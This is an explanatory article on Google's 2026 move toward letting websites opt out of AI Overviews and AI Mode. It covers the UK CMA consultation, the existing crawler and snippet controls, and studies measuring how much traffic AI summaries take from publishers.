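# Google's 2026 plan to let websites opt out of AI search features, and the UK consultation behind it

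## What did Google announce on 28 January 2026?

On 28 January 2026 Google said it was "exploring updates to our controls" that would let websites opt out of "Search generative AI features" while staying in the ordinary search results. The main features are AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results page, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search. Google made the announcement in a blog post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. Tobitt (2026), in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, attributed the post to Ron Eden, Google's principal for product management.

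That same day the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, opened a consultation on a rule that would require Google to offer such a choice. The CMA had gained the power to set rules for Google on 10 October 2025, when it designated the company as having "strategic market status" in search. By the CMA's count, Google handles more than 90% of UK search queries. A binding rule followed on 3 June 2026.

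An AI Overview is a short passage, with links to web pages, that a generative model writes in reply to a search. Google puts it at the top of the results when its systems determine that a generative response would help, according to *A closer look inside AI Mode*. In its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, Google writes that overviews "often don't trigger", because they appear only when its systems expect them to add something to the ordinary results. Searchers cannot switch the feature off, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can choose a filter called Web that shows only text links. Google also warns there that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

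AI Mode gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. Google says it divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once. On phones, someone who types a follow-up question under an AI overview is taken to AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first search. The two features may use different models, so the same question can bring up different links in each. Publishers (the CMA's word for anyone who puts content on the web, from a national newspaper to a recipe blog) worry that either feature may give readers the substance of a page without their visiting it.

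### The post, claim by claim

Eden began with the tools that sites already had. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) may and may not visit. Google had since added controls for image previews and for featured snippets, the extracts that sometimes appear in a box above the ordinary results. Eden noted that these controls also apply to AI Overviews. The most recent tool was Google-Extended, which Eden said lets sites manage how their content is used to train Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

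All of this was accurate, but it could leave readers thinking that sites had more control than they did. The snippet controls that limit what an AI Overview can use also limit the extract under the ordinary link, and Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews, as Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* explained. Eden came close to admitting this limitation by writing that the new controls would let sites "specifically" opt out of the AI features.

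Google's promise was weak, because "exploring" commits a company to very little. Search Engine Journal read the post as exploration, not a product roadmap. But in its consultation paper of the same day, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA reported that Google thought a control of roughly this kind was technically feasible. The main open question in January was therefore probably whether Google would build it, and on what terms. The CMA had also published a list of possible measures in June 2025, which gave Google seven months to think about them. By 18 March Google had moved from "exploring" to "developing", as the CMA noted in its final decision, also titled *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

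One of Eden's two conditions was that new controls should avoid "breaking Search" and giving people "a fragmented or confusing experience". The post doesn't give an example of the breakage or explain how anyone would measure it. In a mild case, an AI overview about a local story might be missing, or rely on poorer sources, because the best-informed newspaper had opted out. In a more serious case, Google might have to maintain one set of models for AI answers and another for ranking links, a burden it had already raised with the CMA. The concern fits the way Google describes its product. In May 2026 it was still telling site owners that AI is "integral to how Search functions".

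The other condition was that controls be "simple and scalable for website owners". A single switch for a whole site is simple enough for the owner of a small shop to use without hiring a developer. But a newspaper with hundreds of thousands of pages might want its recipes in AI Overviews but not its investigations, which a single switch would not allow. The CMA was asking for control down to the single page, so there was a potential disagreement between Google and the regulator from the first day.

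Eden's post gave no date or technical design for the new controls. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the design would determine how practical an opt-out was for publishers, whether Google chose a new instruction for crawlers, a setting in Search Console (its free tool for site owners) or something else. Eden also did not say where the controls would apply. He mentioned only the UK regulator, but the key sentence refers to "sites" in general, so publishers outside the UK could not have told whether they were included. He did not mention payment for content, or the figures the CMA wanted Google to provide on how often a site's pages appear in AI answers. Some of this became clear in June, when Google began testing a toggle in Search Console, which it introduced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

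The post was also vague about what a site would be opting out of. Eden wrote about "features", but Google can use the same web page in several ways to produce an AI answer, and a site's owner might object to only some of them.

### From a web page to an AI answer

In an invented example, a local newspaper, the *Eastmere Courier*, reports that the council is closing the town's swing bridge for repairs and will reopen it on 14 May.

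Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving results. There is no central register of web pages, so Google has to find the article, either by following a link from the *Courier*'s front page or by reading a list of pages that the newspaper submits. Googlebot, Google's main crawler, then downloads the text and images. Google also runs the page's code in a recent version of its Chrome browser, because many sites use code to load part of their content, which Google might otherwise miss.

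The next step is indexing, in which Google analyses the page's words, title and images and checks whether the page duplicates another one. If a regional news site has reprinted the bridge story, Google groups the copies and picks the one it considers most representative. It may then store what it has gathered in the index, a large database spread over thousands of computers. Google does not guarantee any of this, and some pages it crawls never enter the index.

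When a resident searches for "Eastmere bridge reopening", Google's systems look through the index for matching pages and rank them using hundreds of factors, which can include the person's location, language and device. The *Courier*'s article appears as a title and a link, usually with a snippet, a line or two of text that helps the resident decide whether to click. Before Google introduced AI-written answers, its use of the article in search ended about there.

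If Google's systems determine that an AI Overview would be useful, the model may generate further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Here they might be "Eastmere bridge diversion" and "Eastmere bus changes May". Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the index for these searches, and the model uses specific information from those pages to write its answer. This is called grounding, and engineers also call it retrieval-augmented generation. The resident sees perhaps two sentences with the reopening date and the diversion, and a link to the *Courier*. A page can be linked only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet.

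An AI Overview therefore depends on the same index and core ranking systems as the list of links below it, which helps to explain why Google treats the two as one product. This doesn't mean Google must use every indexed page for both, because choosing which retrieved pages reach the model is a separate step.

### Grounding, training and fine-tuning

Grounding happens during the search, and the model has the article's text available as it writes. Google defines grounding, in a passage Tobitt quoted, as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information". The CMA's later plain-language summary, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), describes it a little more broadly as "formulating and fact checking" responses. The broader description makes it easier to see why publishers care, since the retrieved article supplies much of the answer's content as well as a check on it.

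Training happens earlier. Suppose Google uses the bridge article, along with a vast number of other documents, to train a new Gemini model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and this one article changes them very slightly. Afterwards the model can respond without looking the article up. It might be able to reproduce the reopening date, or it might have retained nothing recognisable from the article.

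If the council finds rust and postpones the reopening to 2 July, the *Courier* updates its story, Googlebot fetches the new version, and a grounded answer can then give the right date. A model without grounding has only what it learned in training, which may include the old date or no date. Google similarly told the CMA that a model relying solely on patterns from training would be static, often outdated and prone to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

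Opting out also works differently for grounding and training. When a site opts out of grounding, Google can stop supplying its pages to the model. This generally takes a few days with the control Google later built, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Removing an article from a trained model is much harder, because the article isn't stored in any one place in the parameters. The CMA accepted this in its final decision, and Google does not have to remove content that went into a model before the publisher opted out.

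Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. Google trains the Gemini-derived models behind AI Overviews to write answers that closely follow the snippets and links a search returns. A fine-tuning example might pair the resident's question and the *Courier*'s article with a good two-sentence answer. This would be meant to make the model better at summarising news reports in general, whether or not it retains anything about Eastmere.

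Google's position was that fine-tuning helps a model learn how to process information, not what current information to display, and so doesn't create a substitute for a publisher's website. This is a reasonable description of the technique's usual purpose, but it doesn't resolve the publishers' complaint. They also wanted a say in any use of their articles that improved Google's summaries, even when no particular summary drew on a particular article. The CMA eventually classed fine-tuning as training, so "training" in the UK rule covers both.

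Eden's sentence about opting out of "features" most naturally refers to grounding and display. A site that opted out would no longer supply text for AI answers or appear as a link in them. It is unclear from the sentence whether opting out would also affect training and fine-tuning. Google's later control supports this reading because it stops grounding and links in the AI features, while site owners who also want to limit training have to use Google-Extended. Even then, Google may still use the site's pages to run Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems understand the language in people's queries.

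In January, a single Googlebot visit to the *Courier* could collect pages for ordinary search listings, for AI Overviews and AI Mode, for Google's AI products outside Search (such as the Gemini assistant), and for developing the models that power them. If the newspaper blocked Googlebot to avoid one of these uses, it would risk losing the ordinary search listing that brings in its readers.

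## Why could a site not leave AI Overviews and stay in Google Search?

Before 2026, Google had no setting that removed a site from AI Overviews without also affecting its ordinary search results. To keep its text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, a site had to either leave Google Search or give up the extract under its links. Google-Extended, the one control Google had designed for generative AI, had no effect on either feature.

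The bluntest way to leave AI Overviews was to block Googlebot with two lines in robots.txt. By September 2025, Google described robots.txt rules for Googlebot in its guide for site owners as "the control for site owners" over crawling for Search, which includes both the ordinary results and the AI features.

A tag called noindex does much the same for a single page. It is a line in the page's code that tells search engines not to show the page in their results. A page with this tag cannot appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode either. Googlebot has to visit the page to find the tag. If the site also blocks Googlebot, Google ignores the tag, according to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*.

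Few publishers could afford either method. The CMA analysed data from a group of news publishers and found that Google Search and Google's article feed, Discover, accounted for 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher estimated in an internal document that losing all its organic (unpaid) traffic would cost about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions. A publisher could either become invisible to most people in the UK who search the web or let Google keep using its work without payment. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's director of global public policy, calling this an "unenviable choice".

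### Staying listed without an extract

The nosnippet tag came closest to an opt-out. It leaves a page's link in the ordinary results but removes the text snippet and any video preview, although a still image may remain. Google applies the tag to every kind of search result, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. It says the tag prevents the page's content from being "used as a direct input" for those two features. The page also loses its links inside the AI answers, because those links require a snippet.

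Using nosnippet kept a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removed the extract under the page's ordinary search link. That extract gives people a reason to visit the page, whereas an AI overview may discourage them from visiting.

Publishers could already use Google's tags to treat some of its products differently. For example, a publisher could address nosnippet to "googlebot-news" to remove its extracts from Google News while keeping them in web search. But Google recognised only two such names, "googlebot" and "googlebot-news", and had no separate name for AI Overviews.

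Google also had two narrower controls. With max-snippet, a site sets one character limit for both the extract Google may show and the text its AI features may use as direct input. The limit doesn't apply to content that a publisher has licensed to Google or supplied as structured data, which is information labelled for machines to read, such as a recipe's ingredients. With data-nosnippet, a site marks a passage within a page that Google should leave out of snippets, though Google can still use structured data inside that passage.

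Neither gave precise control over what appeared at the top of the page. Even with the older featured snippets, a low max-snippet value makes a page less likely to appear but doesn't guarantee that it won't, according to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*.

Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in robots.txt. Googlebot still fetches the pages, but Google agrees not to use them to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app and in some developer products. Before 2026, the choices compared like this:

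| Control | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini training and grounding outside Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot in robots.txt | Site drops out | Site drops out | Googlebot collects no new text |
| noindex | Page drops out | Page drops out | Page is missing from the index used for grounding; no specific promise on training |
| nosnippet | Link stays, extract goes | Page's text drops out | No stated effect |
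| max-snippet or data-nosnippet | Extract is shorter or omits a passage | Less text is available | No stated effect |
| Google-Extended | No change | No change | Site opts out of the products Google names |

### The bridge story with its tags

Suppose that in 2025 the editor of the *Eastmere Courier* wants the bridge story to appear in ordinary results with its extract. She doesn't want Google to use it in AI Overviews or train Gemini on it.

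With no restrictions in place, a resident who searches for the bridge might see an AI overview with the reopening date and, further down, the newspaper's listing, which shows its headline and a line about the repairs.

The editor starts with robots.txt:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The resident sees no difference. Google should now leave the story out of training for future Gemini models and out of grounded answers in the Gemini app, but the overview can still use it. The editor therefore adds a tag to the article's code:

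```
<meta name="robots" content="nosnippet">
```

This takes effect only after Googlebot has visited the page again, which Google says can take several days to several months. That may be too late for a story about a bridge that reopens in a fortnight. Search Console had a faster tool for temporarily hiding a page, but it hid the page from all of Search.

Once Google has processed the tag, the overview no longer includes the *Courier*'s text or link. The resident may still see an overview with the right date, because the council's website gives it too. The *Courier*'s headline appears below the overview, perhaps with a photograph, but with no text to suggest that the article contains anything more.

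A character limit doesn't solve the editor's problem. If she replaces `nosnippet` with `max-snippet:20`, the extract becomes almost useless, but the overview could still give the date, because "Reopens on 14 May" is only 17 characters long. She could use `data-nosnippet` to hide the sentence with the date, but then the ordinary extract would lose the date too. No combination of these settings gives her the listing she wants without the overview.

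### What did losing the extract cost?

The best-known figure comes from Google and predates AI Overviews. In a February 2019 blog post, *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described an experiment on search results in the EU. Google was lobbying against Article 11 of the draft directive, under which services such as Google News would need a licence from press publishers to show extracts of their articles. Legislators were still deciding how much text a service could show without a licence.

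The experiment tested what would happen if Google could show only web addresses and very short fragments of headlines, without preview images. Every version substantially reduced traffic to news publishers, Walker wrote. Even a "moderate" version, which showed the publication title, the address and video thumbnails, reduced traffic by 45%. Many people went to non-news sites, social media and video platforms instead. Google searches rose as people looked for other ways to find the news.

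Walker used the result to argue that extracts help publishers and that Article 11 would hurt the industry it was meant to protect. Fortune (2019) described the test as part of Google's lobbying. Seven years later the CMA used the same number against Google. If removing detail from a listing makes a publisher lose nearly half its traffic, a control that removes detail gives publishers little real choice.

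The CMA reasonably described the display in the experiment as "broadly in line" with what nosnippet produces, but there are differences. A nosnippet listing keeps the article's headline. Walker's "publication title" might mean the headline or just the newspaper's name. If it meant the name, the experiment showed people less than nosnippet would, and 45% is too high an estimate for nosnippet.

Other differences could make the figure too low. The experiment seems to have stripped down the listings of news publishers in general, whereas a newspaper that adopts nosnippet alone has to compete with rivals that still have their extracts. Search results in 2019 also had no AI-written answer above the links, and it is hard to know how one would change the result. Walker's post gives no sample size or duration, and Google had an obvious reason to publicise a large number.

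The figure is therefore decent evidence that the loss would be large, but it is a poor guide to how much any one site would have lost in 2025. Google would find it hard to dismiss, because it published the figure itself to make the same point about extracts. The CMA also cited internal Google data on the effect of nosnippet, but withheld the figures from the published paper. The CMA thought the tag would probably hurt a page's ranking as well as its appeal to readers.

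A publisher could not easily tell from its own data how many readers it would lose by leaving AI Overviews and AI Mode, because Search Console counted visits from them within its total for web search. The *Courier* could have put nosnippet on half its articles and compared the clicks, but the result would have combined the harm from losing the extract with any benefit from leaving the overview. How much traffic AI Overviews take from publishers is also disputed.

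### Why Google-Extended did not fill the gap

Unlike nosnippet, Google-Extended didn't hurt a site in ordinary search. Google's documentation says the setting doesn't affect whether a site appears in Search and isn't a ranking signal. Google had kept it separate from Search altogether, so it didn't help with AI Overviews either. In guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*, Google told site owners to use other tools to manage what Search showed.

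Google introduced the setting on 28 September 2023, Search Engine Journal reported. At first it let publishers decide whether their sites would "help improve" Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, and the generative tools in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. A publisher could reasonably wonder whether "help improve" covered only training or also looking up a page to answer somebody's question.

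After publishers complained, Google rewrote the description. The new version named both uses, training "future generations of Gemini models" and grounding, and listed the products where each applied. It was clearer, but the phrase "future generations" still did not commit Google to anything about models it had already trained.

The CMA found that publishers were still unsure in January 2026 what the setting covered. Google defined it by listing products, so publishers could not tell whether it covered new AI services or existing ones that weren't on the list. Google's guide for site owners referred to limiting training and grounding in "some of Google's other systems" without naming them. The CMA wanted a definition based on what a service does with publishers' content, so that Google could not appear to pick which services counted.

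Google-Extended also combined training and grounding in one setting, so a newspaper could not let the Gemini app cite its latest stories with a link while refusing to let Google train models on its archive. Because the setting is in robots.txt, it suits whole sites and sections better than single articles.

It was harder to learn from the documentation how the setting affected training. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, explained in court in May 2025 that DeepMind could not train on the content of a site that had opted out. A government lawyer then asked whether Google's search division, once it had received a Gemini model from DeepMind, could train that model further on the same content. "Correct – for use in search," Collins replied, in an exchange that Tobitt quoted from Bloomberg.

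Liz Reid, Google's head of search, testified that her division fine-tuned its models on opted-out content, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). That document is one side's summary of the evidence, but it is consistent with what Google told the CMA. The CMA's January paper recorded that Google-Extended did not let publishers opt out of fine-tuning within Search, to the extent that Google did any.

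As a result, one part of Google could be barred from using an article while another part could still use it. A publisher that had read "training" in its ordinary sense would probably have expected the block to cover more. By mid-2026 Google was also directing site owners to Google-Extended for the models behind Search's AI features.

### The options Google considered in 2024

Collins and Reid were testifying in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained the monopoly illegally, and in spring 2025 he was hearing arguments about remedies. One exhibit was a set of Google slides, *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024). SGE stood for Search Generative Experience, the earlier name for AI Overviews. According to Tobitt, Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, prepared the slides. They were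 updated on 12 April 2024, about a month before AI Overviews launched in the US.

The slides asked how much control publishers should have and listed six possibilities:

- leave the existing controls alone;
- add nothing, but tell publishers that nosnippet affects more than display;
- let publishers keep sections of a page out of indexing, training and display;
- let publishers keep content out of features that answer a question directly, without losing ordinary snippets or ranking;
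- let publishers keep content from being displayed in SGE, while Google continued to train on it;
- let publishers refuse the use of their content for grounding in SGE.

The opt-out from grounding is close to what publishers were still asking for in 2026. Tobitt reported that the slides marked it as a "hard red line". They recommended repositioning nosnippet, at least for the time being, and said Google should "silently update" its documentation. They advised against saying that nosnippet opted sites out of training, because the company didn't want to discuss the difference between training Gemini and training SGE. They also advised against saying that the tag opted sites out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization", though a note added that there might be some flexibility on this.

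The recommendation is not in doubt, but reports disagree about what another label on the slides, "likely unstable", referred to. Tobitt applied it to the option of changing nothing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) applied it to the nosnippet plan that Google appeared to have adopted, but said this might be a misreading.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which represents online creators, called the document "a little bit damning" because it showed that Google knew of a range of options and chose the one that protected it most. A Google spokesperson said the document was an early list that "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions". Both comments are in NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a syndicated Bloomberg report.

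Google is right that a line on a slide doesn't show that its engineers could have built the option, or what that would have required. But Google's next steps closely resembled the recommendation. It added no new control for AI Overviews, and by November 2024 it was telling Press Gazette, Tobitt's publication, that publishers who objected to them should use nosnippet or data-nosnippet. The remark about monetisation also suggests Google's reasons were partly commercial. At the least, Google had identified the option before AI Overviews launched and decided not to offer it.

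Reid gave the court a technical reason for resisting opt-outs. The Justice Department wanted publishers to be able to opt out of training for individual models, and out of individual AI products. Reid said a Search page can have several AI features, and Google doesn't build a separate model for each. She argued that if publishers could choose which features to be in, every feature would need its own model. This, she said, would require a large investment in chips and make it harder to deliver answers quickly.

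Her objection is a good argument against a separate training opt-out for every feature, but a much weaker one against a single opt-out from grounding, since Google could withhold a page from the model without training a new one. The slides had listed grounding and training as separate choices a year earlier.

Mehta rejected the opt-out remedy in *United States v. Google LLC* on 2 September 2025, so Google could leave its controls as they were. He wrote that the remedy "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts" (Mehta, 2025). Those acts concerned the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also considered the remedy an improper demand for "overly regulatory requirements". He did accept that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", as Digiday reported.

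## How much traffic do AI Overviews take from websites?

AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites by about 38% on the searches where they appear, according to the best published experiment, which studied Americans using desktop computers (Agarwal and Sen, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). Across all searches the loss is probably closer to a sixth, because most searches don't produce an overview. Google has also measured the effect in the UK, but the result isn't public.

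Google also measured this with a randomised trial, which the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) describes briefly. Google took queries that would normally trigger an overview and compared clicks when the overview appeared with clicks when it did not. This is a good comparison because chance decided who saw an overview, whatever they were searching for.

Clicks to publishers' sites fell when the overview appeared, but the CMA redacted the percentage, the UK figure and a note on what the experiment did not account for. It also withheld the size of the fall across all searches, saying only that the size seemed to be partly due to overviews appearing on a minority of queries. The CMA did describe the effect on publishers' traffic as "significant".

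### An experiment outside Google

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar trial without Google's help. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had planned for about 1,500, according to their registered design, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

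Each participant installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure whether there had been one.

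Those two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google had an overview to show for about 42% of them. The table shows the results, excluding clicks on adverts.

| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google had an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

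The 38% fall is the drop from 0.61 to 0.38. Where Google had no overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the groups simply had different habits. Across all searches the fall is 19%, or about 16% without the small gap in the third row, which is probably due to chance.

According to PPC Land, Agarwal and Sen revised the paper on 17 June 2026 and now put the fall at 39.8%. The difference from the first draft's figure is too small to matter.

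Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. On those searches, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference. Google chooses where each overview goes, and the searches that get a lower one may be of a different kind, so these results don't show that moving overviews down the page would fix the problem. The highest-ranked sites had the most to lose, and clicks on the first ordinary result roughly halved, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search.

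AI Mode may take more traffic than overviews do. People sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for those using Google as usual. Their figure was lower even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which would tend to raise it. But this result is only suggestive, because many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or worked around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of AI answers.

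The main result is reliable for the people studied, who were fairly heavy users of desktop Chrome. The effect could be larger or smaller on phones. A UK estimate would also need the share of UK searches that show an overview. In June 2025 the CMA described this share only as "a minority", and it has risen slightly since.

### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Google launched AI Overviews across the US in May 2024, but only began launching them in the EU in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used that delay to study traffic to Wikipedia. They took about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and compared how visits from search engines to each language version changed between December 2023 and December 2024. They did the same with English and French.

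In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 after it, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, although overviews were not yet a standard part of Google in Germany. English traffic was therefore 5.45% lower than if it had followed the German pattern. The French comparison gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia was losing about 100 million search visits a month.

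The Wikipedia figure is much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 38%, which measures what happens when an overview appears. The Wikipedia figure measures what happened after Google made overviews available to some of Wikipedia's readers, most of whose searches still didn't show one. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by about 13%, close to the 16% loss across all searches in the experiment. This calculation is rough because Google extended overviews to other countries during 2024.

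The method assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in step if Google had never launched overviews. The two did move closely together before the launch, and a test with a false launch date in March found no effect. But the result isn't very robust, because it holds only if any unrelated drift after the launch was no more than 40% of the largest change between the languages before it (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese gives a fall of 16.5%, three times as large. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the Japanese figure only to support the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers are less similar and the period was shorter. The study is good evidence that Wikipedia lost search visits, but weaker evidence of how many.

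AI Overviews may have helped some other sites, such as Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit had less to lose than Wikipedia because it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results, and more to gain because overviews cite it often.

### What Pew saw people do

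The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, which first published them in 2025 in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. A later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), describes the researchers' method.

Pew used software to record the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the overview on 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview (26%, compared with 16% for pages without one).

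Chapekis and colleagues say they can't make causal claims from this. Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an overview. Someone who searches for a newspaper by name will almost certainly click through to it, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may find all they need on the results page, with or without AI. If Google shows more overviews for the second kind of search, results pages with overviews will get fewer clicks even if the overviews have no effect. Outsiders can't fully correct for this because Google doesn't publish its criteria, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

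The Pew researchers controlled for the length of each query, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click, but these controls don't capture what the person wanted from the search. After these adjustments, the odds of a click for a short, simple query were still about half as high when an overview appeared. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer queries.

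Agarwal and Sen's experiment can be used to check how much that matters. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks and those without led to 0.63. That gap of 40% comes from the same kind of comparison that Pew made, and the random comparison gave 38%. The choice of searches therefore hardly distorted the answer, at least in that sample, which makes Pew's gap of nearly half more believable than its design alone would justify.

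Pew's click rates are less reliable than the gap between them. Its researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and then checked whether the next site each person visited was among the links. Results change, especially for news, so they would have missed some clicks. They also looked at no more than three sources in each overview. The missed clicks may help explain why Pew recorded clicks on 15% of visits to pages without an overview, while about half of such searches led to a click in the 2026 experiment.

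### What publishers' own figures add

The CMA puts Google's share of news publishers' referrals at 37%, based on 13 responses to its requests for information. This shows how much publishers depend on Google, but doesn't measure how much traffic they have lost. Google Search accounts for about 28 percentage points and Discover for the other 9. The split matters because, at the time of the consultation, Google was still testing AI summaries in Discover and had not brought them to the UK.

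The 28% figure comes from only thirteen news publishers, and a recipe site or an online shop might depend on Google much more or much less. Still, it allows a rough estimate for newspapers. If overviews cut a newspaper's visits from Google Search by 16%, as the US experiment suggests for searches as a whole, they would cut its total visits by about 5%. The true figure could be quite different, because nobody outside Google knows how often UK news searches produce an overview.

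Individual publishers report much larger falls. Business Insider's traffic from ordinary search results dropped 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The company cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

These losses are serious, but they are poor evidence about AI Overviews. Two of the three years in the Business Insider figure came before Google launched them in the US. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. On Wikipedia, the fall in German was more than two-thirds as large as the fall in English. Changes to Google's ranking, competition from chatbots and changes in what people want to read could all contribute, and a single site's figures can't separate their effects.

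UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate by SparkToro, a market research company, that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. Many of those searches might have ended without a click even if there were no AI Overviews, since half of all searches in Agarwal and Sen's study did so when the extension hid the overviews.

### Google's case

Google says overviews are good for the web as a whole. Liz Reid, its head of search, made this argument in August 2025, a few weeks after Pew published its findings. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that clicks from ordinary results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before, meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly return to the results.

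Reid's explanation was that overviews lead people to search more and ask longer questions, and that the results page now shows them more links. She said that someone who wants the date of the next full moon may not click, but that this was already true of Google's older answer boxes. People who want to study a subject or buy something still click, she said, and arrive better informed. She also argued that traffic was moving towards forums, videos and first-hand accounts, so some publishers could gain visitors while others lost them. She dismissed reports of dramatic declines as often based on flawed methods, isolated examples or falls that began before the AI features.

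This case is coherent, and Reid's criticism fits the Business Insider figure well. Reid also points out a gap in studies that count clicks per search, since total traffic could stay the same if people clicked less per search but searched more.

Google says overviews increase use of its search engine by more than 10% in the US and India for the types of query that show them, MediaPost reported. Suppose 100 such searches would have produced 61 clicks without overviews. If overviews led people to make 110 searches instead, the experiment's rate of 38 clicks per 100 searches would produce about 42 clicks. People would have to make about 160 searches to bring the clicks back to 61.

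Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how much people searched. Those who saw overviews made 98 searches on average, about five more than those who didn't, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out the 10% increase Google claims, and two weeks may be too short for people to form new habits. It suggests, however, that a 10% increase would be far too small to make up for the traffic websites lose.

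Reid's claim of stable traffic could be true even if overviews take clicks away, because the total number of Google searches may be growing for other reasons and making up for the loss. Publishers want to know how many visits they would have had without overviews, and a comparison with last year doesn't measure that. Reid gave no underlying click figures, and Google didn't disclose how many queries led to a click, as Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out.

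The limited evidence on click quality is against Google. In a 2026 interview covered in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, picks up a fact and leaves. If so, the remaining clicks should be noticeably better. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 clicks are bounces, and an overview removes 38 clicks, 30 of them bounces. That leaves 10 bounces among 62 clicks, so the bounce rate falls from 40% to 16%.

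Agarwal and Sen looked for such a difference and found none. People who saw overviews left the sites they visited about as quickly, and spent about as long on them, as people who didn't. Google's measure covers far more searches, and Google may define a bounce differently, so a modest improvement is still possible. Google records billions of clicks a day and could settle the matter by publishing its data.

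Overviews contain links, as Reid says, but few people click them. In Pew's data, sources inside overviews received roughly one click for every eight on the ordinary results below. Agarwal and Sen found that links in overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Google has been improving these links, and the rate at which people clicked them more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, according to figures it gave the CMA. The CMA withheld the rates themselves, so it is impossible to tell how high they were to begin with.

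The claim that traffic is moving between sites has better support. The Reddit result is consistent with it, as is the finding that the highest-ranked pages lose the most clicks. If so, an average loss of 16% could include sites that have gained visits and sites that have lost far more.

### Why an opt-out would not simply reverse the loss

These studies compare searches with an overview to searches without one, or places where Google offers overviews to places where it doesn't. But a site that opts out withdraws only its own pages, and the overview may well remain.

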